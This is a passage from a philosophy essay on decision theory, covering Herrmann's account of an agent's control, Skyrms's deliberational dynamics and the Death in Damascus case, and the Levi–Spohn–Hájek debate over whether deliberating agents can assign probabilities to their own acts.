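The new probability that she stays is (4.95 + 11.25) / 61.2 ≈ 0.26 given a storm, and 4.95 / 25.2 ≈ 0.20 given that she learns of the storm. The warning now appears to make staying less likely, so she fails to meet the definition, even though her preferences haven't changed.

In *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, Abram Demski describes a similar effect in a choice between two paths. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. At first, the traveller's choice is independent of which world he is in. After a change of representation, taking the left path becomes evidence for the world with the swamp, though he still prefers to go left. Demski regards this as a counterintuitive fact about the Jeffrey–Bolker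 theory rather than a misuse of it.

The weak condition therefore requires there to be a fact about which credences are really the agent's, and her preferences alone may not determine whether she has partial control.

### Allowing for slips

The pessimistic hiker's problem suggests a repair. When the warden is silent, the hiker should compare her acts given his silence, not given ⊤, because the acts' desirabilities given ⊤ average over everything he might have said. In general, we should use U(A | L(E)) in place of U(A | E). This change is not enough on its own, because she is certain to stay when he is silent, so crossing has no desirability given his silence.

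Suppose, then, that whatever she learns, there is one chance in a hundred that she absent-mindedly does the opposite of what she thinks best. On the repaired condition, each member Aₙ of the partition must have a possible learning event L(Eₙ) such that

1. U(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) > U(Aₘ | L(Eₙ)) for every other member Aₘ, and
2. P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) is close to 1.

As before, whenever the first clause holds for a learning event, the second must hold too. The pessimistic hiker now passes if her slips have nothing to do with the weather.

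| What she learns | Value of crossing | Value of staying | Probability of the better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | −100 | 0 | 0.99 |
| No storm | 100 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Nothing | −20 | 0 | 0.99 |

The definition needs both changes to include her. If we allow slips but keep the old comparison, crossing still has a desirability of about 94 given ⊤, so she fails the condition. The repaired condition also works for the hiker whose warden always answers. We could measure partial control by comparing her credence in an act after evidence that favours it with her credence after evidence that doesn't. With the guide who overrules her one time in five, those credences are 0.8 and 0.2.

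Slips are psychologically plausible, and Jeffrey's account of trying allows for something like them. Herrmann quotes Joseph Sneed, who wrote in 1966 that an agent's chosen act should have a probability "near one" after deliberation, because the agent really believes only that he can try.

However, austerity allows slips into the model only if the agent believes in them. If the hiker is certain that she never slips, a theorist who adds slips attributes possibilities to her that she rejects. The repair would make her control depend on slight unreliability, even though someone who is certain of doing what she decides would seem to have more control.

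Even if she does believe in slips, it matters why they happen. Suppose that after the warden's silence she sets out by mistake only on fine days, when the sun tempts her outside before she has thought. Crossing after silence is then worth 100, because it happens only in clear weather, but it remains very unlikely. She fails the repaired test for the same reason she failed the original. We would have to require her slips to be unrelated to the weather, or else ask how good it would be if she were made to cross, which brings back causal probability.

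The repair also makes the test easier for onlookers to pass. If the warden always answers, and the hiker's sister always hears his answer by radio, she would pass the repaired test for whether the hiker crosses.

### Acts an agent is certain never to do

One objection is that the definition leaves out agents who are certain of what they will do. Suppose the mountain guide is certain that he will never abandon a client in a storm. He gives "I abandon her" credence 0, so austerity excludes it from his algebra. No partition then contains both abandoning her and staying with her, so on Herrmann's account he does not see himself as controlling which he does.

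Most of us would say that whether the guide stays is entirely up to him. He stays because of the kind of person he is, and we would give him more credit for staying than we would give someone who had to think about it. In a 2009 paper that Herrmann quotes, Jennie Louise distinguishes what an agent won't do from what she can't do. If an agent can do something but won't, there are relevantly similar possible worlds in which she does it. The tracking conditions don't distinguish the guide, who is certain that he won't leave, from a hiker who is certain that she can't because she wrongly believes that the door has jammed.

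Herrmann accepts this result. He cites Skyrms's view that someone who is certain what she will do doesn't need to deliberate, and that someone who thinks deliberation might change her mind should not be certain. Skyrms allows an act with credence 0 on the list of alternatives, where the agent ignores it, but Herrmann doesn't count it as an act. Isaac Levi used a related point about certainty to argue that deliberating agents cannot assign probabilities to their own acts.

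Herrmann treats remarks about acts we did not perform the way he treats regret, as lessons for similar choices in future. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist would answer that although a deterministic agent can take only one action, agents do well by imagining worlds in which their actions differ. Herrmann can agree as long as the agent is still uncertain which of those worlds she is in. The dispute is about what she may imagine once she is certain. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that an event with probability 0 may still be possible, such as the temperature at noon taking a particular exact value.

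I find Herrmann's reply adequate for choices about which the agent has nothing left to decide. It works less well for the guide, because the model also leaves out his reason for staying, which is that abandoning his client would be terrible. Abandoning the client ought to have a very low desirability in the model, but a proposition outside the guide's algebra has no desirability. Richness requires the model to include all his reasoning, and this reason seems to be part of it.

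If he had even a tiny credence that he would abandon her, abandoning her would again have a desirability, but he might still lack control. Control requires each member of the partition to be the best one given something he might learn. If nothing he could learn would make abandoning her the best thing to do, he fails this test, so the strength of his commitment still counts against his having control.

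### Two equally good paths

Suppose the hiker picks the left of two equally good paths. On Herrmann's account of ties, the world settles which path she takes, and she does not control it.

This seems wrong, because she could easily have responded to a reason to go right. If she had heard that there was a coin on the right-hand path, she would have gone that way. Whether this matters on Herrmann's account depends on what she thinks she might learn. Suppose she thinks that a coin is equally likely to be on either path, and that she might hear where it is. If she hears, she will certainly take the path with the coin. If she doesn't, the two paths are exactly tied, and she picks either with equal probability.

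She now passes the strong test. News of a coin on the left makes going left better, and she is certain to go left if she receives it. The same is true of the right. If she learns nothing, the first clause is false of both paths, so her indifference doesn't violate the test. Herrmann's condition therefore excludes only ties that nothing she might learn could break. If she becomes certain that there is no coin, she loses control over which path she takes, though her legs still respond to reasons as they did before.

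Herrmann could accept this too, since the agent's deliberation could no longer make a difference. This is a reasonable account of what is worth deliberating about, but it does not explain why people who pick one of two identical paths usually think that they, and not the world, have settled which way they go.

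## How credence in one's own act changes during deliberation

An agent who has not yet decided is usually unsure what she will do, and she becomes surer as she thinks about it. Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, explained that she can be unsure even of an act fully in her power because her preferences may change before the time comes to act. Suppose that at five in the morning the hiker prefers crossing to staying, and she has to leave at seven. If her credence that she will still prefer crossing at seven is 0.9, her credence that she will cross should also be about 0.9, even though nothing would stop her.

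*The kinematics of belief and desire*, which builds on Jeffrey's work, treats a change of preference as making up one's mind, not as a mechanical result of desires and new information. But anyone who hopes to explain choice by credences and desires will want to know what making up one's mind consists of. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) offers a mechanical answer, a rule that changes an agent's credences about her own acts in small steps. He assumes that a deliberating agent can have such credences, which some philosophers deny.

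### Skyrms's rule

Skyrms represents an undecided agent by the probabilities she assigns to her acts, which he calls her state of indecision. The value of the status quo is the average of the values of her acts, weighted by those probabilities. If the hiker values crossing at 40 and staying at 0, and gives each a credence of 0.5, her status quo is worth 20. An act's covetability is the amount by which its value exceeds that of the status quo, or 0 if it is no higher. Crossing has a covetability of 20 and staying has a covetability of 0.

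Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, states the rule for the next credence as

p′(A) = (k × p(A) + cov(A)) / (k + the sum of all covetabilities).

The agent's index of caution, k, is a positive number. The higher it is, the more slowly she moves towards acts that look better than the status quo. Desirability has no natural unit, and doubling every desirability value has the same effect as halving k, so k is meaningful only once we have chosen a unit.

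With k = 10, the hiker's credence that she will cross rises from 0.5 to (5 + 20) / (10 + 20) ≈ 0.83. The next three steps raise it to 0.9, 0.93 and 0.94. After n steps, her credence that she will stay is 1 / (4n + 2), which approaches 0 but never reaches it.

The agent did not need to deliberate step by step, because the value of crossing was 40 at every step. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, makes this complaint about another of Skyrms's rules, which multiplies each act's credence by the ratio of its value to that of the status quo. In Harper's example, one act is worth 1 and the other 0.5, and after eight steps the agent's credence in the better act is still only 0.995. Skyrms says that deliberation is trivial in such cases and that the agent should just calculate and maximise. He means the step-by-step process for agents whose calculations give them a reason to calculate again.

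### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known case of this kind in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in the city listed in Death's appointment book. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. The entry is based on a prediction of where he will be, and such predictions are right 99% of the time. He survives if he and Death are in different cities. Surviving is worth 10 to him, and dying is worth 0.

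Suppose his credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.8. His credence that Death will be there is then

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794.

Travelling would not alter the book, so, following the causal rule, he evaluates both acts using 0.794. Going to Aleppo is worth 0.206 × 10 = 2.06, and staying in Damascus is worth 7.94. The status quo is worth 0.8 × 2.06 + 0.2 × 7.94 ≈ 3.24, so staying has a covetability of about 4.70. With k = 10, his new credence in Aleppo is 8 / 14.70 ≈ 0.54.

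Now that he is less likely to go to Aleppo, Death is less likely to be there, so he has to recalculate.

| Step | Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.06 | 7.94 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 4.57 | 5.43 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 4.91 | 5.09 |

The credence's distance from 0.5 roughly halves with each further step. At 0.5 both acts are worth 5, so neither is covetable and the process stops. Skyrms calls such a stopping point a deliberational equilibrium. The hiker reaches hers when she is certain that she will cross, and the man reaches his when his credence is evenly divided between the two cities.

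If he followed the evidential rule, his credences about which city he will go to would not change. The probability that he survives, given that he goes to a particular city, is 0.01, so each city has a desirability of 0.1 whatever his credences are. For example, an initial credence of 0.8 would stay at 0.8.

Joyce (2009) argues in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that the man shouldn't simply stay in Damascus after his first calculation, even though staying looks much better at that point. On Joyce's view, the causal rule determines how an agent should evaluate her acts at a given moment, but she should act on the evaluation only once it takes account of all her relevant evidence. The man's preference for Damascus is evidence that he will stay there, and so that Death will look for him there. Joyce adds that an agent should be able to believe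 that she will do what her evaluation favours. At step 0, staying looks good only because the man thinks he probably won't stay.

### How much depends on the rule

Skyrms allows many rules besides the one with k. He requires only that a rule "seek the good", which means that it may raise an act's probability only if the act is better than the status quo, and must raise the total probability of all such acts. Harper reports Skyrms's result that an equilibrium for one such rule is an equilibrium for all of them, as long as the agent's other credences respond continuously. So an agent's equilibria do not depend on her index of caution.

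Whether an agent's credence settles may depend on k. If the man in Damascus has k = 1, his credence in Aleppo goes from 0.8 to 0.14, then to 0.88, then to 0.12, and never settles, because he overreacts to each calculation. With k = 10 it settles, though his desires and initial credences are the same.

This matters if we want to explain choice and control through credences and desires alone. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects to a rival model by Ellery Eells in which agents differ in how urgently they want to reach a decision. He argues that whether someone rushes or procrastinates is not part of her preferences as decision theory represents them, so Eells has in effect proposed a new decision theory. The same could be said of k, the speed at which an agent's inclinations shift. An observer could measure this speed, so it is hardly a mysterious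 power of choice, but it is a fact about the agent in addition to her credences and desires.

Joyce describes a further choice that the rule leaves open. In an example from Andy Egan, you have a gun aimed at King Alfred, whose death would be good. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and refraining 0. Your credence that you have a brain lesion is 0.3. People with the lesion shoot 70% of the time and always miss. People without it shoot 10% of the time and never miss. Shooting is initially worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, but the more likely you are to shoot, the more likely it is that you have the lesion. Shooting and refraining are equally good when your credence in the lesion is 0.5.

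The credence in shooting that goes with this depends on what you hold fixed as you deliberate. Joyce compares two policies.

| | Held fixed | Credence in shooting at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Free updating | The probability of the lesion, given each act | 0.6 |
| Constrained updating | The probability of each act, given the lesion or its absence | 0.4 |

The free deliberator takes her growing inclination to shoot as evidence that she is more likely to shoot than most people, whether or not she has the lesion. Joyce thinks this suits someone with a libertarian view of free will, on which the lesion does not limit what she may choose. The constrained deliberator thinks that without the lesion her chance of shooting is still 10%, however inclined to shoot she feels. Joyce associates this with compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even though it has causes. He leans towards constrained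 updating but admits that he has no principled argument against the alternative.

Under constrained updating, an agent's credence that she will shoot can never rise above 0.7, the probability of shooting among people with the lesion. She could not become certain that she would shoot even if she had excellent reasons to, so she would fail Herrmann's test for complete control. Yet constrained updating looks like the natural policy for an agent who regards her acts as effects of her brain.

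Herrmann's richness requirement suggests a way to avoid choosing a policy. If an agent's algebra includes propositions about what she will learn from her own reasoning, she already has a credence in the lesion given that she shoots and has learned a particular result. Those credences determine what stays fixed, which may be neither of the things in the table. Skyrms's agents have no such propositions, so a theorist has to supply the policy for them.

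### Calculation as a way of learning

The man in Damascus receives no new information between one step and the next. His credences change only because he calculates. In the simplest Bayesian theory this can't happen, because agents are already certain of all logical and mathematical truths and so learn nothing by calculating.

The process also seems to conflict with the principle of reflection. At step 0 the man has a credence of 0.8 that he will go to Aleppo. If he knew that his credence would be 0.54 a minute later, reflection would require him to have that credence now. He can reply that he doesn't know this until he has done the calculation, and by then his credence is 0.54. So the process makes sense only if we regard the result of a calculation as something he can discover.

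I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for probabilities that change through this kind of thinking. In a passage Harper quotes, Skyrms considers using a much larger algebra in which each result counts as evidence that the agent could update on in the ordinary way. He thinks this fits badly with his interest in calculations an agent carries out in real time. Instead, he appeals to blackbox learning, in which the agent need not be able to say what evidence moved her. His deliberators are therefore only qualitatively Bayesian. Their credences move in the direction we would expect from rational learning, but the rule does not derive the size of each step from any evidence.

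Harper shows that in some games the steps are not even Jeffrey shifts, which change the probabilities of the agent's own acts but leave all probabilities conditional on those acts unchanged. In his example, Row can comply with a threat or defy it, and Column can carry out the threat or back down. Each works through the other's calculations as well as their own. Between two steps, Row's credence that he will defy rises from 0.545 to 0.624, and his credence that Column will back down rises from 0.692 to 0.782. If Row were learning about Column only through his own changing inclination, the probability that Column backs down given each of Row's acts would be the same at both steps. But to fit these figures, the probability that Column backs down given that Row defies would have to be about 1.2, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1.

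Row is also learning directly from Column's calculations, so perhaps we shouldn't expect a Jeffrey shift. But the example shows how little the qualitative standard explains. Herrmann counts the result of a calculation as evidence, so he has to use the larger algebra that Skyrms avoids. He can do this because his agents are ideal reasoners who can still learn from a sum. But he then has to explain what credences such an agent should have about her unfinished calculations.

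### Arntzenius's agent, who is always in equilibrium

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, keeps Skyrms's equilibria but drops the process of reaching them. He doubts that an ideally rational agent could ever have the wrong credences and need to correct them. He proposes that such an agent is in equilibrium all along, and that describing how she gets there only helps us think about the problem. If there are several equilibria, she is in one with the highest value.

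His argument for equilibrium starts from regret. In another of Egan's examples, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is one is only 0.01, so by the causal rule pressing is worth 8.9. But his credence that he is a psychopath given that he presses is 0.9, so once he is sure he will press, pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he regrets his decision before he has carried it out. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure he isn't a psychopath and regrets that decision too.

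Arntzenius concludes that Johnny should have the credences at which pressing is worth exactly as much as not pressing, rather than settle on either option. Arntzenius gives these credences as 10/110 for pressing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but this seems to be a slip, since pressing would then still be worth 10 − 110 × 9/110 = 1. The two options are worth the same when Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which requires a credence of 10/99, or about 0.10, that he will press.

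Game theorists define a mixed decision as a plan to perform each act with a certain probability, and usually imagine someone throwing dice to choose the act. Arntzenius thinks we seldom have suitable dice in our heads. For him, making a mixed decision is just having certain credences about one's acts when deliberation ends. Decision theory then evaluates those credences rather than the acts, which he calls odd, "to say the least". Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal.

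Arntzenius's account is thoroughly naturalistic in one respect, because it treats a decision as just a state of credence. But Johnny will either press the button or not, and his credence of 0.10 doesn't determine which. According to Joyce, an agent in equilibrium may do anything that still has positive probability, and whatever she does, she is only picking. Her act probabilities measure how strongly she is drawn to each act, and are no longer simply predictions of what she will do.

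On Herrmann's account, when an agent's options are tied, the world rather than the agent determines which one he takes. The man in Damascus could therefore deliberate flawlessly for hours and still have no control over where he goes, unless he thought he might learn something about where Death is. This description of his predicament is not absurd, because he has considered all his reasons and they don't favour either city.

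### Evaluating an act of probability zero

Deliberation that ends in certainty raises a different problem. When the hiker becomes certain that she will cross, her credence in staying is 0 and the desirability of staying is undefined, so she can no longer say what was wrong with it. Skyrms's rule postpones this problem because her credence in staying remains above 0 after any finite number of steps, so the slowness Harper objected to has some use. But an ideal agent who is always in equilibrium is certain from the beginning.

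In the five-and-ten problem, an agent proves that taking the ten-dollar bill would yield nothing, so it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call the proved claim a spurious counterfactual. The error is stable because the agent never takes the ten and so never finds out what it would have brought. They admit that they tilted the example by having the agent take the five if its proof succeeds and the ten by default. An agent that accepted any proof about the payoffs and then took the better bill would take whichever bill was better according to the first proof it found.

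One might try to fill the gap with values from nearby. Huttegger does this for a conditional probability that is undefined when an act has probability 0, requiring it to behave there as it does when the act's probability is very small. This is sensible when those nearby values are themselves sensible, but they may not be. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.001 that she will take the ten in a daze and lose it, and a credence of q that she will take it deliberately and keep it. The desirability of taking the ten is

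10q / (q + 0.001).

If q is 0.5, this value is nearly 10. If q is 0.0005, it is about 3.3, which is less than the five dollars she could have for certain. An evidential deliberator who starts with q at 0.0005 will lower it further, and each reduction makes taking the ten look worse. She never divides by zero, but she still forgoes an extra five dollars because she initially thought she was unlikely to take the ten deliberately.

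The causal rule gives a better result here, because an agent can suppose that she takes the ten deliberately however unlikely she thinks it is. But the explanation then again needs causal probability in addition to credences and desires. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an agent who can prove what it will do must suppose something logically impossible when it considers doing anything else, which most existing accounts of supposition don't cover.

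A common remedy in artificial intelligence is forced exploration, which makes an agent occasionally take an act at random. If the agent in our example takes the ten at random one time in a hundred and keeps it, the desirability of the ten is always at least about 10 × 0.01 / 0.011 ≈ 9.1, and she chooses it. Over many rounds she also sees what each bill is worth, so she won't hold a mistaken belief about the ten for long.

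An agent who has learned to take the ten but still explores by taking the five one time in a hundred loses five cents a round on average. A hiker choosing between a good path worth 100 and a glacier worth −500 loses 6 a day on average if she tries the glacier one morning in a hundred, and she may die there before she can use what she learns. She would also fail Herrmann's test for complete control, because she could never be certain of doing what her evidence favours.

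What an agent learns by letting a coin decide may not apply to the acts she chooses herself. Suppose the man in Damascus could face Death's prediction many times, and sometimes let a fair coin decide where he went. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so on those days he would survive half the time. But if he concluded that travelling to Aleppo gives him an even chance of survival, and then chose to go there, Death would be waiting 99 times in a hundred.

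## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own acts

Herrmann's conditions apply to an agent who has credences about what she will do while she is still deciding. Spohn denies that a decision theory should give her such credences, as does Levi (2007) in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. "Prediction" in Levi's title means any credence about one's own act, including 0.5. The claim applies only to acts the agent is deciding on now, so the hiker may still predict what other people will do and what she herself will do next week.

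Levi separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain that she won't take it. The strong thesis is that she shouldn't assign a probability to taking any particular option, and may be certain only that she will take exactly one of them.

The strong thesis would make Herrmann's conditions useless. The conditions use the hiker's credence in crossing given each thing she might learn. Together with her credences about what she will learn, these conditional credences fix her credence in crossing. In the first story about the warden, she gives 0.2 to a storm warning, 0.3 to good news and 0.5 to silence, and she crosses unless he warns her. Her credence that she will cross is therefore 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. To avoid this credence, she would have to give up her opinions about the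 warden or about how she would respond to him.

Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that a ban on credences about one's own acts during deliberation would spread to many other beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can have none that she will worry. His credences about his own act would also vanish when he began deliberating and reappear when he stopped, and neither change would be a response to evidence. In another case, you know a great deal about two people's decisions and know that you are one of them, but not which one. Under the ban, you can't have credences about both choices, but you have no reason to drop one rather than the other.

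Hájek admits that a defender of the ban can accept all this. But Herrmann can't, because an agent with such gaps in her credences reasons about herself differently from how she reasons about everything else, which richness rules out.

### Betting on one's own acts

The usual way to measure someone's credence is to find the highest price she would pay for a bet. Suppose the hiker has finished her calculations, and values crossing at 40 and staying at 0. Someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if she crosses, at a price of p. She now has four options, with these values:

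| | She accepts the bet | She refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| She crosses | 41 − p | 40 |
| She stays | −p | 0 |

At any price below 1, she does best to accept the bet and cross. Her fair price is therefore 1, and if her credence equals her fair price, she is certain that she will cross. By the same reasoning, a bet on staying is worth nothing to her. Levi concludes that credences about one's own options become 1 and 0. By the weak thesis, staying is then no longer an option for her.

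Spohn gave a different argument in 1977. A person accepts a small bet on an ordinary event when the price, as a share of the payout, is below her credence in the event. The hiker treats bets on her own act differently. She accepts a bet on staying if the net gain is more than the 40 she gives up by not crossing, and otherwise refuses it.

| Price | Payout if she stays | Net gain | Price / payout | Does she accept? |
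|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 30 | 0.03 | No |
| 1 | 51 | 50 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 450 | 500 | 50 | 0.90 | Yes |

The first row suggests that her credence in staying is at most 0.03, but the last suggests that it is at least 0.9. Spohn infers that she has no credence about whether she will stay.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty of assigning probabilities to one's own present acts to Frank Ramsey's theory of credence. On that theory, to have a credence is to be disposed to choose some gambles over others. If we offer an agent a bet on whether she will accept a gamble she is now considering, we only add a prize for accepting it. From her response we can learn how much she wants the prize, but not how likely she thinks she is to accept. So on Ramsey's theory, she has no credences about her present acts. But it is easy to describe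 an agent who has them. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone assistant works out probabilities for his acts from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If we count the man and the assistant as one agent, that agent has credences about what he is choosing.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), and Hájek both reply that offering the bet changes the credence we wanted to measure. Suppose the hiker will certainly cross unless her companion offers her a bet on staying with a net gain of 50, in which case she will stay. If her credence that he will offer it is 0.1, her credence that she will stay is also 0.1. Once he offers the bet, her credence that she will stay rises to 1, so we can't use the bet to measure her earlier credence. Herrmann compares such bets to measurements in quantum mechanics that disturb what they measure. He also sees the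 change as an example of credence following desirability, although a hiker who always notices whether she has received an offer would not meet his conditions as he states them.

Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory*, adds that Levi's bet bears only on the end of deliberation, when nobody disputes that the hiker is certain what she will do. A small bet offered earlier gives a different result. Suppose that before she speaks to the warden, someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if she crosses. The prize is too small to change how she will respond to anything he might say, and it would be foolish to settle on crossing before she has heard him. She expects to win with probability 0.8, so her fair price is 0.8, which is the act credence we calculated from her other credences.

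Levi would say that in this case she is betting on a later choice. In his reply to Rabinowicz, he distinguishes two contexts. If an agent controls whether she does A, a bet on A doubles her options, as in the first table. If she doesn't control this, she can only accept or refuse the bet, and her fair price reveals an ordinary credence. But the hiker waiting for the warden fits neither description well, because she is still trying to decide whether to cross and can't yet tell which act is better.

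We may also be able to measure act credences without bets. Hájek thinks a diner who is still deliberating can judge that he is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and much more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. Herrmann already relies on such comparative judgements to fix an agent's credences, because the agent's preferences do not determine them.

### Whether act probabilities do any work

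Levi says he always meant his argument to depend on the assumption that credences are fair betting rates. An agent could coherently have act credences that play no part in her bets, but he thinks they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. His case therefore also depends on their being useless.

Spohn also made this claim in 1977, and in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* he says that parsimony was always his main point. An agent evaluates her options and takes the best one. He knows of no decision rule, including the evidential one, that uses an act's probability to determine whether the act is best. He accepts that an agent can easily predict what she will do once one act comes out best, but her prediction follows from her decision and adds nothing to it. So on his view a model of her decision should leave such probabilities out, even though she may well have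 them. He sets aside cases of trying and weakness of will, which would include the marathon runner who might give up on the road.

Spohn is right about the hiker's original decision, since crossing has a value of 40 whether her credence that she will cross is 0.1 or 0.9. Herrmann points out that a proposition's probability does appear in Jeffrey's formula for its desirability, U(A) = v(A) / P(A), but he calls this role "fairly underwhelming".

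Act probabilities do more when an act is evidence about something that affects its value. At the start of his deliberation, the man in Damascus used his credence of 0.8 that he would go to Aleppo to calculate a credence of 0.794 that Death would be there. The calculation also works in reverse. If x is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, then

0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.794,

and the only solution is 0.8. If he trusts Death's predictions to this degree, he can't have an opinion about where Death will be without having one about where he will be himself. Without either, he can't evaluate his acts by the causal rule.

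Levi accepts the corresponding result for Newcomb's problem, the standard case of a predictor who foresees an agent's choice. He concludes that such predicaments "are not proper decision problems". His position is consistent, but anyone who thinks the man in Damascus has a decision to make will take that example as evidence that act probabilities are useful.

Spohn uses the omission of act probabilities to support the causal rule. If a model contains no probabilities for an act, it can't represent anything as making the act more or less likely. Using a standard theory that derives causal relations from probabilities, he infers that the act has no causes in the agent's model and is therefore evidence only for its own effects. But parsimony seems too weak to support this inference. The hiker who becomes lethargic before storms believes that falling air pressure makes her less likely to cross.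 We can leave that belief out of a model because her evaluation doesn't need it, but she still has it.

Rabinowicz suggests a modest use for act probabilities, which is to save effort. If the hiker thinks she is very unlikely to take the glacier, she can spend less time studying its map. This is sensible when the probability reflects what she knows about glaciers, but it can also mislead her. An agent who ignores an act because she thinks she is unlikely to do it may never find out that it was the best one, much as the agent in the five-and-ten problem never finds out what the ten-dollar bill is worth.

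Joyce grants that act probabilities explain nothing themselves, but he thinks they accompany things that do. One is his Efficacy condition, under which an agent who controls an act is certain that deciding on it would bring it about. If the hiker is certain that she will do whatever she decides, her credence that she will cross equals her credence that she will decide to cross, so she can't have one credence without the other.

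Liu and Price ask why she needs a credence that she will decide to cross. Efficacy concerns only what would happen if she decided to cross, and some philosophers treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones, as Hájek himself has long argued we should. If they are right, she can be certain of crossing given a decision to cross without having any credence in the decision. Joyce's other argument then becomes more important. He thinks an agent's growing confidence that she will decide to cross helps cause her to cross, so an explanation of her behaviour has to mention that confidence.

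Herrmann uses act probabilities to identify an agent's options, whereas Spohn starts with a list of acts and asks whether their probabilities are useful in choosing among them. Herrmann considers the agent's credences about events, including the hiker's crossing, and asks which of these credences would follow desirability as she learned more. Those that would are about things she controls. The test therefore requires the agent to have credences about her own acts.

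This is a good answer to the objection that act probabilities have no use, because a decision rule needs a list of options before it can select one. It also weakens the appeal to parsimony. Spohn's model contains fewer credences than Herrmann's, but it takes the list of options as given. Anyone happy to start with that list will see no gain in Herrmann's approach. The answer also works only if the conditions identify the right options, and as Herrmann states them, they exclude some hikers who plainly control whether they cross.

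### The argument from vacuity

Levi's other argument concerns the purpose of principles of rational choice. He calls an option admissible if rationality permits the agent to take it, given her beliefs and desires. A principle of choice should at least sometimes rule out an available option as inadmissible. He argues that it never will if she has credences about her own acts. In the hiker's case, the argument has three steps.

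1. She is certain that she will choose rationally, and that crossing is better than staying. So she is certain that she will cross.
2. If she is certain that she will not stay, then staying is not available to her.
3. Crossing is therefore her only available option, and the rule "take the best available option" excludes nothing.

Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he rejects act credences to avoid it. He does not say that the result is incoherent. Someone may accept that she only ever has one option, or several equally good ones.

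The second step must show that an option is not a serious possibility, which doesn't follow from its having probability 0. Levi notes that the proportion of heads in an endless run of fair tosses will settle at one half with probability 1, though it remains possible that it won't. An option could likewise have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility. Levi uses the bet to rule this out. The hiker would pay the full price of 1 for a bet on crossing, without holding back even an infinitesimal amount, so he thinks she must be absolutely certain that she will cross. In Herrmann's framework, the distinction between probability 0 and impossibility makes no difference, because an agent's algebra leaves out every proposition with credence 0.

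Frederic Schick reached the same conclusion without appealing to bets in *Self-Knowledge, Uncertainty, and Choice* (1979). His agent knows what his options will be, how he will rank them and what rule he will use to choose. He also knows that he will not change his mind and will do whatever he chooses. He can therefore work out what he will do, so when the time comes he has no question left to settle and, Schick says, no choice to make. Herrmann stresses that the rule need not be rational. Suppose the hiker knows that she always does the safer thing, even when she thinks the risk is worth taking. She can then predict that she will stay as easily as a rational hiker can predict that she will cross.

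Hájek objects that a rational agent need not be certain that she is rational. If the hiker gives a credence of 0.01 to staying by mistake, staying has a positive probability, and the rule excludes it. Herrmann answers that it would be a "sorry conclusion" if only agents who doubt their own rationality could choose, and that Schick's argument requires only that the agent know her own rule. But this does not answer the objection, because an agent can also be slightly unsure which rule she follows. The hiker has this kind of doubt if we allow for slips, as we did to repair the tracking conditions.

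A better answer for Levi is that the hiker who allows for slips assigns probability 0.01 to staying absent-mindedly, but still assigns 0 to thinking the matter through and then choosing to stay. A principle of choice is supposed to exclude that choice, but she already regards it as impossible.

### Being able to do what one certainly won't do

Joyce accepts that an agent becomes certain of what she will do, but he denies that this takes away her other options. He calls an act a serious epistemic possibility if it can have a positive probability given the agent's certainties, and a serious practical possibility if rationality requires her to take account of it in deciding. Levi thinks that any act that is epistemically impossible for her is also practically impossible.

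For Joyce, this depends on why she is certain. If the hiker is certain that she will not cross because snow has jammed the door, she has nothing to decide. But if she is certain only because she has decided to stay, nothing outside her prevents her from changing her mind. If she did, she would lose her evidence that she will stay and gain conclusive evidence that she will cross. Since she controls the evidence, Joyce says, it can't rule out crossing as a practical possibility. Hájek similarly holds that a diner who has no doubt that he will order red wine can still order white.

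Herrmann thinks that Joyce and Hájek both violate austerity. An agent who is certain that she won't change her mind gives credence 0 to changing it, so if she is still able to change it, that ability makes no difference to what she expects to happen. He calls it a basic power that they have added to her theory of the world, and in Joyce's case something "dangerously close to libertarian free will". He also sees no reason to treat facts about her own decisions differently from facts about doors. A Bayesian argument supports him, since someone who changes her credences only by conditioning on evidence can never lose a certainty. Herrmann adds, following Skyrms, that if the hiker thinks she might change her mind, she should not yet be certain that she will stay.

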